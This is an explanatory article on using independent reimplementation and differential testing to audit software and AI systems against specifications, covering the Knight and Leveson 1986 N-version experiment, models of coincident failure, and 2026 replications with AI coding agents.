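# Independent reimplementation as a way to audit AI systems against their specifications

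## What comparing two implementations can and cannot show

Independent reimplementation is a way to check a software system against its specification. Someone builds a second system from the same specification, without using the first one's code or outputs. A tester then gives both systems the same inputs and examines where the outputs differ. Engineers have compared programs this way since around 1980, first in software for shutting down nuclear reactors and later in flight controls and compilers. The method is relevant to AI auditors because they often have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the code, the internal activity or the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds).

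A specification is any statement of what a system is supposed to do, whether in prose, code or logic. A language model's specification may be a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution). A specification violation is an output that the specification rules out. The auditor compares the system under audit, called the target, with another system, called the reference, which may itself be wrong.

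### The oracle problem

To find a violation, a tester needs a way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this an oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to William Howden's work of 1978. Some oracles are easy to apply. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and a program that crashes has failed whatever it was meant to compute. Most outputs are harder to check, so although a machine can generate millions of test inputs, a person may have to work out by hand what each output should have been. Barr and colleagues regard this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, as a bottleneck for automated testing in general.

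A program's output is hardest to check when people wrote the program to learn the answer, because they have no correct output to compare it with. Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed having another team write the program again, perhaps in another programming language, and comparing the outputs. They called the second program a pseudo-oracle.

A second implementation is rightly called a pseudo-oracle. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Agreement between two programs guarantees neither, since both can give the same wrong answer, and a correct target will disagree with a faulty reference. The second program does save the tester work, because the right output has to be established only for the few inputs on which the programs disagree.

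### What can happen on one input

For any single input, two implementations can produce five combinations of right and wrong outputs, or six if the specification permits more than one right output.

| Target | Reference | Visible difference? | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, same output | No | Nothing is wrong, though a shared error would look the same |
| Right | Right, different output | Yes | A false alarm, or a freedom that the specification leaves open |
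| Wrong | Right | Yes | The target violates the specification |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | The reference has a fault |
| Wrong | Wrong, different output | Yes | Both have faults, if the auditor checks both outputs |
| Wrong | Wrong, same output | No | Nothing; the violation stays hidden |

A difference between two implementations is only a reason to go back to the specification. *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), William McKeeman's account of testing C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, reports that the comparisons turned up new bugs every day, most of them in the compilers that DIGITAL was using as references. A tester who assumed the references were correct would usually have blamed the wrong program.

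A coincident failure occurs when both implementations fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Comparing outputs misses the failure only when they match. This can happen because of a shared fault, which is the same mistake in separately produced implementations. Experiments have found that implementations written by separate teams fail together more often than they would by chance.

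Comparison may miss a fault on one input but reveal it on another, however. In an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), Susan Brilliant and John Knight define a fault's failure subspace as the set of inputs on which it causes a failure. Comparison will never find two faults that have identical subspaces and produce identical wrong outputs, but if the subspaces only overlap, it will find the faults after more tests. Suppose a fault in the target makes one output in 1,000 wrong, and the reference gives the same wrong output on nine in ten of those inputs. Comparison then reveals the fault on only one input in 10,000, so random testing needs 10,000 inputs on average to find it instead of 1,000. In the programs that Brilliant and Knight examined, partial overlap was common and an exact match was very rare.

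### Outvoting errors and investigating them

Writing one program several times began as a safety measure for software in operation. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described N-version programming at a conference on fault-tolerant computing in Toulouse in 1978. Several teams implement one specification separately, the versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority output. This is meant to keep the system working despite undiscovered faults. The vote takes place while an aircraft is flying or a reactor is running, so nobody can stop to check which version is right. If two of three versions produce the same wrong output, the voter discards the correct output.

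An auditor who has the same three programs is better off, because one correct version is enough to produce a difference, and an investigation can then settle which version is right. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* makes a closely related comparison between three versions that vote and a pair that shuts down safely whenever its members disagree. It assumes that each version has a probability *p* of being free of faults and, pessimistically, that all faulty versions fail alike. Three versions drawn at random have a fault-free majority with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). The pair is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, the voting triple protects the system half of the time and the pair three quarters of the time. An audit works like the pair, except that a disagreement triggers an investigation instead of a shutdown.

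Engineers recognized early that comparing implementations was useful in testing. Brilliant and Knight, who call it comparison testing, cite work on nuclear plant protection and a report that two versions of an automatic landing system served as good monitors for each other during testing. McKeeman gave the method its present name, differential testing, and demonstrated it with mechanically generated inputs. The DIGITAL system wrote random C programs from a grammar with a probability attached to each rule, ran them through several compilers and filed every case in which the results differed. It then shortened each filed program by deleting statements and simplifying constants as long as the results still differed, typically reducing 500 or 600 lines to a few. That could take more than 10,000 compilations, but McKeeman considered the computer time well spent because it saved a person from reading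 the original program.

### What the reference is made from

The violations a comparison can reveal depend on what the target and the reference have in common. For AI systems, the reference is broadly one of three things: a new implementation written from the specification, the target's own weights running on other software, or a separately trained model.

A program written from scratch by people who have not seen the target's code or outputs can in principle expose any departure from the specification that they do not also make. It can also expose gaps in the specification, because two teams that fill a gap differently will produce different outputs. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Testing the three programs against one another revealed no design faults, only faults caused by omissions or ambiguities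 in the requirements. Five of these faults occurred in one version only, and two occurred in two versions. Comparing just the two versions with the common faults would not have exposed those faults. Misreadings of an unclear specification also tend to survive testing longer than coding errors. In a similar experiment with three versions at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, specification faults made up only 12 of the 104 faults found in all, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing.

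Comparing two implementations cannot show that the specification itself is mistaken. If the specification requires something foolish and both teams comply, the outputs match and neither system violates it.

If a developer has released a model's weights, an auditor can run them on different software and compare the outputs with those of the public service. This is a much narrower test than an independent reimplementation because it reuses the target's own weights. It could expose faults in the serving software, a loss of numerical precision, or a host that has substituted a cheaper model without disclosing it. But the comparison won't reveal violations that come from the weights, such as a trained tendency to give dangerous instructions, because both systems will share them.

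A separately trained model can reveal that kind of violation, provided its own training did not instil the same behaviour. It is hard to know from outside how far this condition holds. The two developers may have trained on much of the same text with similar methods. One model may also have learned from the other's outputs, in which case it is not independent and can inherit the violations the auditor is looking for. If the developers worked from different specifications, each model may be following its own, and the difference in their behaviour would then reflect the difference between the documents.

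### Ten thousand inputs and no difference

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 inputs independently at random, runs the target and the reference on each, and finds no difference. If the two systems disagree on a fraction *d* of all inputs, the chance of this result is (1 − *d*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *d* is about 0.0003. The auditor can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the disagreement rate. This is an example of the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n* when no events occur in *n* trials.

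The bound applies to disagreements. Let *v* be the fraction of inputs on which the target violates the specification, and *s* the fraction on which the target and the reference produce the same violating output. Every violation by the target either causes a difference or belongs to *s*, so

*v* ≤ *d* + *s*.

The test puts an upper bound on *d* but does not measure *s*. If both systems give the same wrong answer on one input in twenty, the 10,000 inputs will contain about 500 violations, and the comparison will detect none of them.

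*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much evidence such clean results provide in tests where people try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the system is risky divided by the probability of that result if the system is acceptable. A ratio near 1 means that the result provides almost no evidence. When two implementations are compared, the ratio is exactly 1 for violations they share in full, because the comparison comes out clean whether or not those violations exist, however many inputs are tested.

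When a comparison can detect a difference between implementations, the strength of the evidence from clean trials depends on how rare the difference is. If the disagreement rate is *a* under the worse hypothesis and *b* under the better one, the likelihood ratio of the worse hypothesis to the better one after *n* trials without a disagreement is [(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)]^*n*. Ten thousand such trials are strong evidence for a rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000, with a ratio of about 0.007. The same number of trials barely distinguishes 1 in 200,000 from 1 in 100,000, with a ratio of 0.95.

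All of this assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently and resemble the inputs that matter. Ten thousand rewordings of one question would not support the bound. If the inputs come from a random generator, the bound applies only to the disagreement rate on that generator's inputs, which may differ greatly from what users send.

### Why language models are harder to compare

An auditor comparing language models first has to decide what counts as a difference. A model normally draws each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so even a model compared with itself would give different answers to most open-ended prompts. Compliance with the specification can also vary between answers. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), every model sometimes failed when the researchers repeated a fixed prompt under fixed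 settings, and estimates from few samples understated the risk. If 5% of the answers to a prompt violate the specification, an auditor needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

The comparison therefore has to be between rates or distributions of outputs. Barr and colleagues note that testers of other systems with varying outputs, such as machine-learning classifiers, have already had to replace plain equality checks with statistical tests. Sampling the same prompts repeatedly is no substitute for using many different prompts, though. A hundred answers to each of 100 prompts give 10,000 outputs but only 100 independent draws of a prompt. If none of those prompts shows a difference, the upper bound on the share of all prompts that would show one is about 3 in 100.

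Many different answers may also be equally acceptable. Compiler testers had a milder version of this problem. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so McKeeman's system reran each suspicious program with added checks and discarded any that went outside the standard. It also printed only a few significant digits of decimal results to ignore rounding differences. These rules were fairly easy to write because the standard specifies where compilers may differ, but a model spec in prose gives an auditor much less guidance on which differences are acceptable.

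One remedy is to compare something coarser than text, such as whether each model answered or refused. This removes most false alarms, but it also misses some real violations. Suppose the specification forbids a model to reveal a client's confidential instructions, and both models reveal them in different words. Because both models answered, the comparison would count them as agreeing. The auditor could instead use a judge model, a language model that classifies whether each output complies with the specification, but then the judge's mistakes would affect the count. Kaur points out that a scoring rule defines the event being counted and so determines its rate. For example, a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers, will report more harm from the same model. A disagreement rate also depends on the rule used to measure it, so an auditor who publishes the rate has to publish that rule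 too.

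## Twenty-seven programs written from one specification, 1986

Early supporters of N-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million. Testers who compared programs relied on a similar assumption, because agreement is weak evidence of correctness if programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption statistically. They noted that two earlier projects could not have tested it because both had counted an output as correct whenever the two versions agreed.

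### The experiment

The programming task, the Launch Interceptor problem, was a simplified anti-missile system from an aerospace company. Each program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes and a set of parameters. It evaluated fifteen conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points were too far apart to fit in a circle of a given radius. It then combined the conditions in pairs with AND or OR, as specified in an input matrix, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program also had to output its intermediate results, so every input produced 241 true-or-false values.

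Twenty-seven graduate students and final-year undergraduates, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question exposed a flaw, everyone received the answer. Few such flaws remained, because the Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in an experiment with three versions, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove the ambiguities that caused trouble there.

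Each student received fifteen inputs and their correct outputs for debugging. Each version then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. The cases differed for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the accepted versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version. The gold version had already run on several million test cases in the earlier experiment, and its code had undergone a detailed review at Virginia. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the gold version's, or if it stopped with an error. Because the experiment compared implementations with each other, it could not have detected a mistake common to all 28. Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake very unlikely, and pointed out that it would only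 have strengthened their conclusion.

### 1,255 coincident failures

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343 and four on 242. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

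Even independent programs would sometimes fail on the same input. If version *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that no version fails on a given input is *P*₀, the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). The chance that exactly one fails is *P*₁ = *P*₀ × Σ *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*), so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, recalculates the expected number of these coincident failures from the observed failure rates and gets 127. The actual number was about ten times as high. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

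Similar teaching at one university does not explain the result, since all the common faults analysed by then involved versions from both Virginia and Irvine. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can compute the angle the points form at one of them, but it has to accept both 0 and 180 degrees. More than one student forgot 180 degrees. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

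However, versions that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. Four versions compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs.

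### Why separately written programs fail together

A simple theory explains how such failures can occur even when the programmers have no contact. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined the population of programs that people might write from a specification. They defined θ(*x*) as the share of that population that fails on input *x*, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. θ(*x*) therefore measures how difficult the input is.

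Suppose two versions are drawn independently from this population. On a fixed input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². For an input chosen at random, the chance is the average of θ² over all inputs:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which is positive unless all inputs that can occur are equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, however carefully a project keeps its teams apart.

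The difference can be large. Suppose θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A random version then fails with probability 0.005. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005², or 0.000025. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times as high. If one version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other version also fails with probability 0.5.

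Eckhardt and Lee worked through a less extreme case, in which a version fails on average on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the population of versions to fail. To bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, a designer would need five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen under the assumed spread of difficulty across inputs.

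These are averages over all the pairs that might have been written. The two programs in a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, and nobody can estimate θ for a new task without commissioning many programs for it.

The model also assumes that both versions come from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller let the two versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance of joint failure becomes

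E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. With the same numbers as before, each method fails half the time on its own hardest 1% of inputs. If the two hard sets coincide, the joint failure rate is again 0.0025. If they half overlap, it is 0.00125. If they do not overlap, it is zero, which is lower than it would be if the failures were independent.

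Bishop describes one way negative correlation arose in practice. In a follow-up to the three-country reactor project, a fault in one program could only turn an output into a 1, while a fault in the corresponding function of another program could only turn it into a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, are more cautious about relying on negative correlation. The correlation in the 1986 data was positive, and the negative correlation that Littlewood and Miller found in another data set came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors.

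It is also hard to know which differences in method matter. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures in the 27 versions to their underlying faults and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would have done little to prevent the correlated failures. Bishop reports that in other experiments the choice of programming language had little effect on common faults. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect much extra protection just from having a reference written in a different language.

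### The critics and the reply

The experiment annoyed the people who had developed N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis and three former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They thought a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

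Some of the criticisms were mistaken. Avizienis and Lyu wrote that the experiment had collapsed 241 conditions into a single launch decision, but the comparison used all 241. Other criticisms applied equally to UCLA's own work, which also relied on students. One programmer in the Irvine group had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, yet their faults correlated with those of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

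Joseph objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would have been inadequate for such software, but explained that the acceptance test only determined which versions entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. They also doubted that more testing would have removed the faults behind correlated failures. An experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson with eight versions had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch them.

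The critics' most important claim was that UCLA had obtained a different result. Its flight-control experiment with six versions found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had counted matching faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and that UCLA had not published a test of it. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers little room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team that included Kelly had tested twenty versions of another program and had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

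Knight and Leveson had a much stronger case than their critics on independence. They had claimed only that the assumption failed for one program, and nobody produced a test in which it held. But the critics had a point about shared faults. Bishop counts only two similar faults in a later flight-control experiment that used stricter procedures and much more acceptance testing, and neither fault appeared in more than two of the twelve versions.

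Bishop raises a different doubt, about the problem rather than the programmers. Many of the launch conditions are true if *any* set of points satisfies them, so a program that misjudges one set still gives the right answer whenever another set qualifies. The error becomes visible only when no other set qualifies. That depends on the input, which is the same for every version, so unrelated errors in two programs tend to surface on the same inputs. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, which makes the Launch Interceptor problem something of a worst case. Real programs mask errors too, so this does not show that versions fail independently, but it is a good reason not to apply the factor of ten to other software.

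Using extra versions still reduced failures on average. Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote. Littlewood and colleagues note that results varied widely around the average, and that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### What a comparison would have caught

In back-to-back testing, engineers test two versions against each other by comparing their outputs. The 1,255 coincident failures are an upper limit on the number this comparison would miss, because two programs that fail on the same input may differ in which of the 241 values they get wrong, and the comparison would then show a difference.

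The 1986 counts are enough to calculate that limit. The 27 versions form 351 pairs. The average pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, while the average version failed on about 702. If an auditor had repeatedly picked a target and a reference at random, the reference would have been wrong on less than 2% of the inputs on which the target failed, so comparing the two would have exposed at least 98% of the target's failures. If the versions had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together on only 0.36 inputs. The actual figure was about 36 times higher, but back-to-back testing would still have worked well on average.

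The average depends heavily on one bad version, which accounts for half of all the failures. An auditor usually has only one pair of programs to compare. An auditor who checked version 8 against version 20 as the reference might have found none of version 8's 323 failures. With any of the six failure-free versions as the reference, the auditor would have found all 323. All of these references had passed the same kind of acceptance test, so nobody could have told them apart beforehand.

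Finding a fault is easier than catching every failure it causes, because one visible difference may be enough. Brilliant and Knight at first concluded from the coincident failures that comparison would be dangerous for critical software, but they reconsidered when they saw how rarely two faults overlapped completely. *On the performance of software testing using multiple versions* (Brilliant, Knight and Ammann, 1990) continued this line of work. If the reference repeats the target's wrong output on a share *r* of the inputs that trigger a fault, random testing takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as long on average to reveal it, which is twice as long for an overlap of one half and a hundred times as long for an overlap of 99%.

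The forgotten 180-degree case shows why it helps to correct the reference and rerun the comparison. Suppose the version that failed 37 times is the target, the version that failed 231 times is the reference, and the reference gives the same wrong output every time the target fails. The comparison shows 194 differences, and the target is right in all of them. An auditor who stops there will conclude that only the reference has a fault. Once the auditor corrects the reference, the same inputs produce 37 new differences, all caused by the target's own violations of the specification.

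Further references help too, but comparison remains weakest on inputs that almost every program gets wrong. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if the target has failed on an input of difficulty θ, the chance that *k* randomly chosen references all fail as well is θ^*k*. Adding a second reference cuts the share of failures that could stay hidden from 50% to 25% at θ = 0.5, but only from 90% to 81% at θ = 0.9.

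As testers fix the faults that make the programs disagree, a growing share of the remaining failures are ones in which both programs are wrong in the same way. Once the programs never disagree, comparing them cannot reveal any failures that remain.

Identical failures can also come from the specification. Knight and Leveson attributed none of their common faults to it, but a multiversion experiment with twenty programs did find such faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were correlated. Most of the seven similar faults were trivial and easy to find with proper testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification, and at least one of them led several versions to produce identical wrong outputs. An auditor's time may therefore be better spent looking for passages in the specification that programmers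 could misread in the same way than commissioning another version.

### Correct programs that disagree

Two programs can also differ when neither has a fault. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so two valid ways of calculating the same quantity may give results that differ in the last digits. A tester can ignore tiny differences in printed numbers, but they matter when a program compares the number with a threshold and acts on the result. Suppose a specification requires an alarm when the pressure exceeds 100. One program calculates 99.9999999 and stays silent, while the other calculates 100.0000001 and sounds the alarm.

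Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that when versions base decisions on such calculations, nothing can guarantee that they decide alike. Rounding before the comparison does not solve the problem, because it only moves the point at which the programs diverge. For example, 1.2345649 and 1.2345651 are almost equal, but to six significant digits they round to 1.23456 and 1.23457.

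The earlier Launch Interceptor experiment had run into this difficulty when differences in precision made correct versions appear to fail. For the 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson required every student to use the same function throughout for comparing numbers to six significant digits. This reduced the false alarms but also helped make the cosine shortcut a fault. With unlimited precision, comparing two cosines works as well as comparing the angles. Near 180 degrees, however, the cosine hardly changes, so angles of 3.14159 and 3.14109 radians differ in the fourth decimal place while their cosines are the same to six digits. Knight and Leveson blamed the students' grasp of numerical analysis, not the specification. If the specification had not covered precision, an auditor would have struggled to call either answer wrong.

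An auditor with only black-box access cannot see how close the target's calculation came to a threshold, but an auditor who built the reference can have it record how close its own calculations came, and can set aside disagreements on inputs that fall within a small margin. The margin has to be narrow, because a wide one would discard the inputs that reveal incorrect treatment of boundary conditions. Knight and Leveson gave this as an example of a mistake that different people tend to make when they explained why they doubted independence in the first place.

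## The same experiment repeated with AI coding agents, 2026

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*) gave AI coding agents the same Launch Interceptor specification that Knight and Leveson had given to 27 students, who each wrote one program. A coding agent is a language model running inside software, called a harness, that lets it write files, run code and correct its mistakes. The researchers used five harnesses (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, and asked each model for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

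The rest of the experiment followed the 1986 design, with a million random inputs, an acceptance test of 200 random cases and the same definition of failure. The new reference was a Python program that passed its own 82 unit tests.

Forty-eight versions passed the acceptance test. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 produced a program that crashed immediately and 4 produced one that gave wrong answers. In the main test, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, compared with 6 of 27 in 1986. According to Shape of Code, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so this difference doesn't show that the agents program better than people do.

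The versions did not fail independently. At least two versions failed on each of 429 inputs, whereas independence predicts about 115 such inputs. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' programs were less alike than the students', because the count treats an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which eighteen fail, and one very bad version, wrong on 10,469 inputs, raises the number of coincidences expected by chance. The excess is much larger within one language. Independence predicts about five coincident failures among the 17 Rust versions, but there were 419.

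### The wrong circle

Two of the fifteen launch conditions caused most of the errors. The ninth is met if three points, taken at a set spacing from the list of radar echoes, are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius. The fourteenth applies the same kind of test with two different radii. To check these conditions correctly, a program needs the radius of the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

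When three points form a triangle, the smallest circle containing them is the same as their circumcircle unless one angle is obtuse. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. The smallest circle containing them has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. It passes through the first two points, and the third is well inside. The circumcircle has to pass through all three, so it is much larger, with its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13.

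Suppose the given radius is 6. The points fit, since a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the faulty program compares 13 with 6 and reports that the points don't fit. A Pascal version written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 first checked that no two points were further apart than the circle's diameter. That check is sensible, and these points pass it, but the program then calculated the circumcircle and still gave the wrong answer.

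Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous to the agents for this fault, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer, and the agents got the geometry wrong.

### The ambiguous angle

The third and tenth conditions are a better example of a weak specification. Each is met when the angle formed by three points differs from π radians, a straight line, by more than a margin ε. A program can measure the angle on the inside of the bend, θ, and check whether it is less than π − ε, or measure the angle on the outside, 2π − θ, and check whether it is greater than π + ε. In exact arithmetic the two checks always agree.

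The versions, however, had to use the comparison function from 1986, which ignores small relative differences. Suppose the function ignores differences below one part in a million, π − ε is 2 radians, and θ is 0.000003 radians smaller. The first program compares these two angles directly. They differ by 1.5 parts in a million, so it treats θ as smaller and the condition as true. The second program compares the corresponding angles on the outside of the bend, which are both about 4.28 radians. The same gap is then only 0.7 parts in a million, so it treats the angles as equal and the condition as false.

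Some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the outside angle, while the reference program measured the inside one. Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures. An auditor could not fairly call them violations, because the specification does not say which angle to use.

### What an auditor would have seen

The 48 versions form 1,128 pairs. In 210 of them both versions failed at least once, and in 121 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different language or vendor did not prevent this. In 81 of the 121 pairs the versions were written in different languages, and in 87 they came from different agents.

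Ron and colleagues were studying voting and did not analyse their data as an audit. The remaining figures in this subsection are calculated from their published counts and are not their own.

The 21 versions that ever failed can be sorted into groups with identical failures, and only one grouping produces 121 matching pairs: one group of sixteen, one group of two, and three versions on their own. The published voting results match exactly if the sixteen all fail on the same 419 inputs and two of the three ungrouped versions, including the worst version, fail on those 419 and others. The shared fault is almost certainly the wrong circle, since the Rust versions in the group of sixteen failed on no conditions except the ninth and fourteenth. Eighteen of the 48 versions therefore probably had this fault, counting the sixteen and those two ungrouped versions.

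Suppose the target is one of the sixteen, and the auditor picks a reference at random from the other 47 versions.

| Reference | Number available | Result of comparing a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the circle fault and no other | 15 | No differences at all |
| Has the circle fault and others | 2 | Many differences, and the target is right every time |
| Does not have the circle fault | 30 | All 419 of the target's failures show up |

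This assumes that two programs with the fault give the same wrong output. That is likely, because each condition is either true or false, so it has only one possible wrong value.

The audit is therefore easy with a good reference. The fault affects 419 inputs in a million, so about 7,150 random inputs give a 95% chance of finding it. With a bad reference, even a million inputs reveal nothing about the target. The acceptance test would not have helped the auditor tell a good reference from a bad one, because a program with this fault has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases. None of the eleven admitted Codex versions failed, so any of them would have made a perfect reference, but the auditor could not have known that beforehand.

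Comparison would have exposed about 85% of the target's failures, averaged over every possible target and reference, versus at least 98% for the 1986 programs. The 2026 figure drops to about 70% without the worst version, whose many failures were nearly all unique to it. The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did, but their failures were more likely to coincide, which is worse for an auditor who relies on comparison.

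With more references, it is much less likely that all of them share the target's circle fault. One randomly chosen reference shares it 36% of the time, two both share it 13% of the time, and three all share it 4% of the time.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three versions to vote. Mean failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

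The mean depends heavily on the one version with 10,469 failures, which accounts for 56% of all failures by single versions. Recalculating from the same counts without that version gives a mean of about 173 for single versions and 123 for groups of three, so voting removes less than a third of the failures instead of two thirds. Voting is very good at suppressing one bad program, as no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. But it cannot correct the circle fault when two of the three versions have it.

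By the same arithmetic, 5,406 of the groups have at least two versions with the circle fault. In 4,590 of these, the third version is right but the voter overrules it. An auditor would instead investigate the disagreement and find the fault.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification is a narrow basis for conclusions, especially when it may be unusually prone to coincident failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a July test of twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem in each of five languages and three prompting styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and simulated majority voting among the rest.

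A solution or voting group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Single solutions had an average reliability of 0.88, groups of three reached 0.90, and groups of five reached 0.91. The researchers also calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if group members had failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of that improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. With independent failures, groups of five would have reached roughly 0.95.

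When all the versions came from one model, the share fell to 0.27 for three versions and 0.24 for five. Mixing languages or prompts made much less difference than mixing models. Even so, no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97.

The independence baseline assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. This is somewhat unfair to the models, because Eckhardt and Lee had shown that unequal difficulty alone makes failures coincide. The researchers partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately. Failures coincided more often than the baseline predicted in both groups, and the excess was larger in the edge cases. Some of the models were small or old by the time of the study, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

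Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty solutions to fifteen of the problems. In one problem, about connections between values on a grid, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same flaw: they relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. The researchers call this an illusion of diversity, which is an accurate description when programs vote on an answer. The different failure patterns still help with finding faults, because comparing programs can reveal a shared misconception if it makes them fail on different inputs, as the cosine mistake did in 1986.

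### Pairing human and AI programs

An audit with one target and one reference resembles a system that fails only when both of its programs fail. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, July 2026) studied such pairs using the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. The programs were solutions to three short tasks from an online programming contest. Thousands were old human solutions, and thousands more were generated by 14 language models in four programming languages.

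The experiment's measure is the average failure probability of a single program divided by the probability that both programs in a pair fail. If the average program fails on one input in 10,000 and failures are independent, the measure is 10,000. At that level of reliability, on a task called 3n + 1, pairs of human-written programs reached 168, pairs of AI-written programs about 3,345, and mixed pairs about 6,342. On a second task, Factovisors, human pairs scored higher than AI pairs. At one failure in 100,000 inputs, human pairs reached 212, AI pairs 119, and mixed pairs 407.

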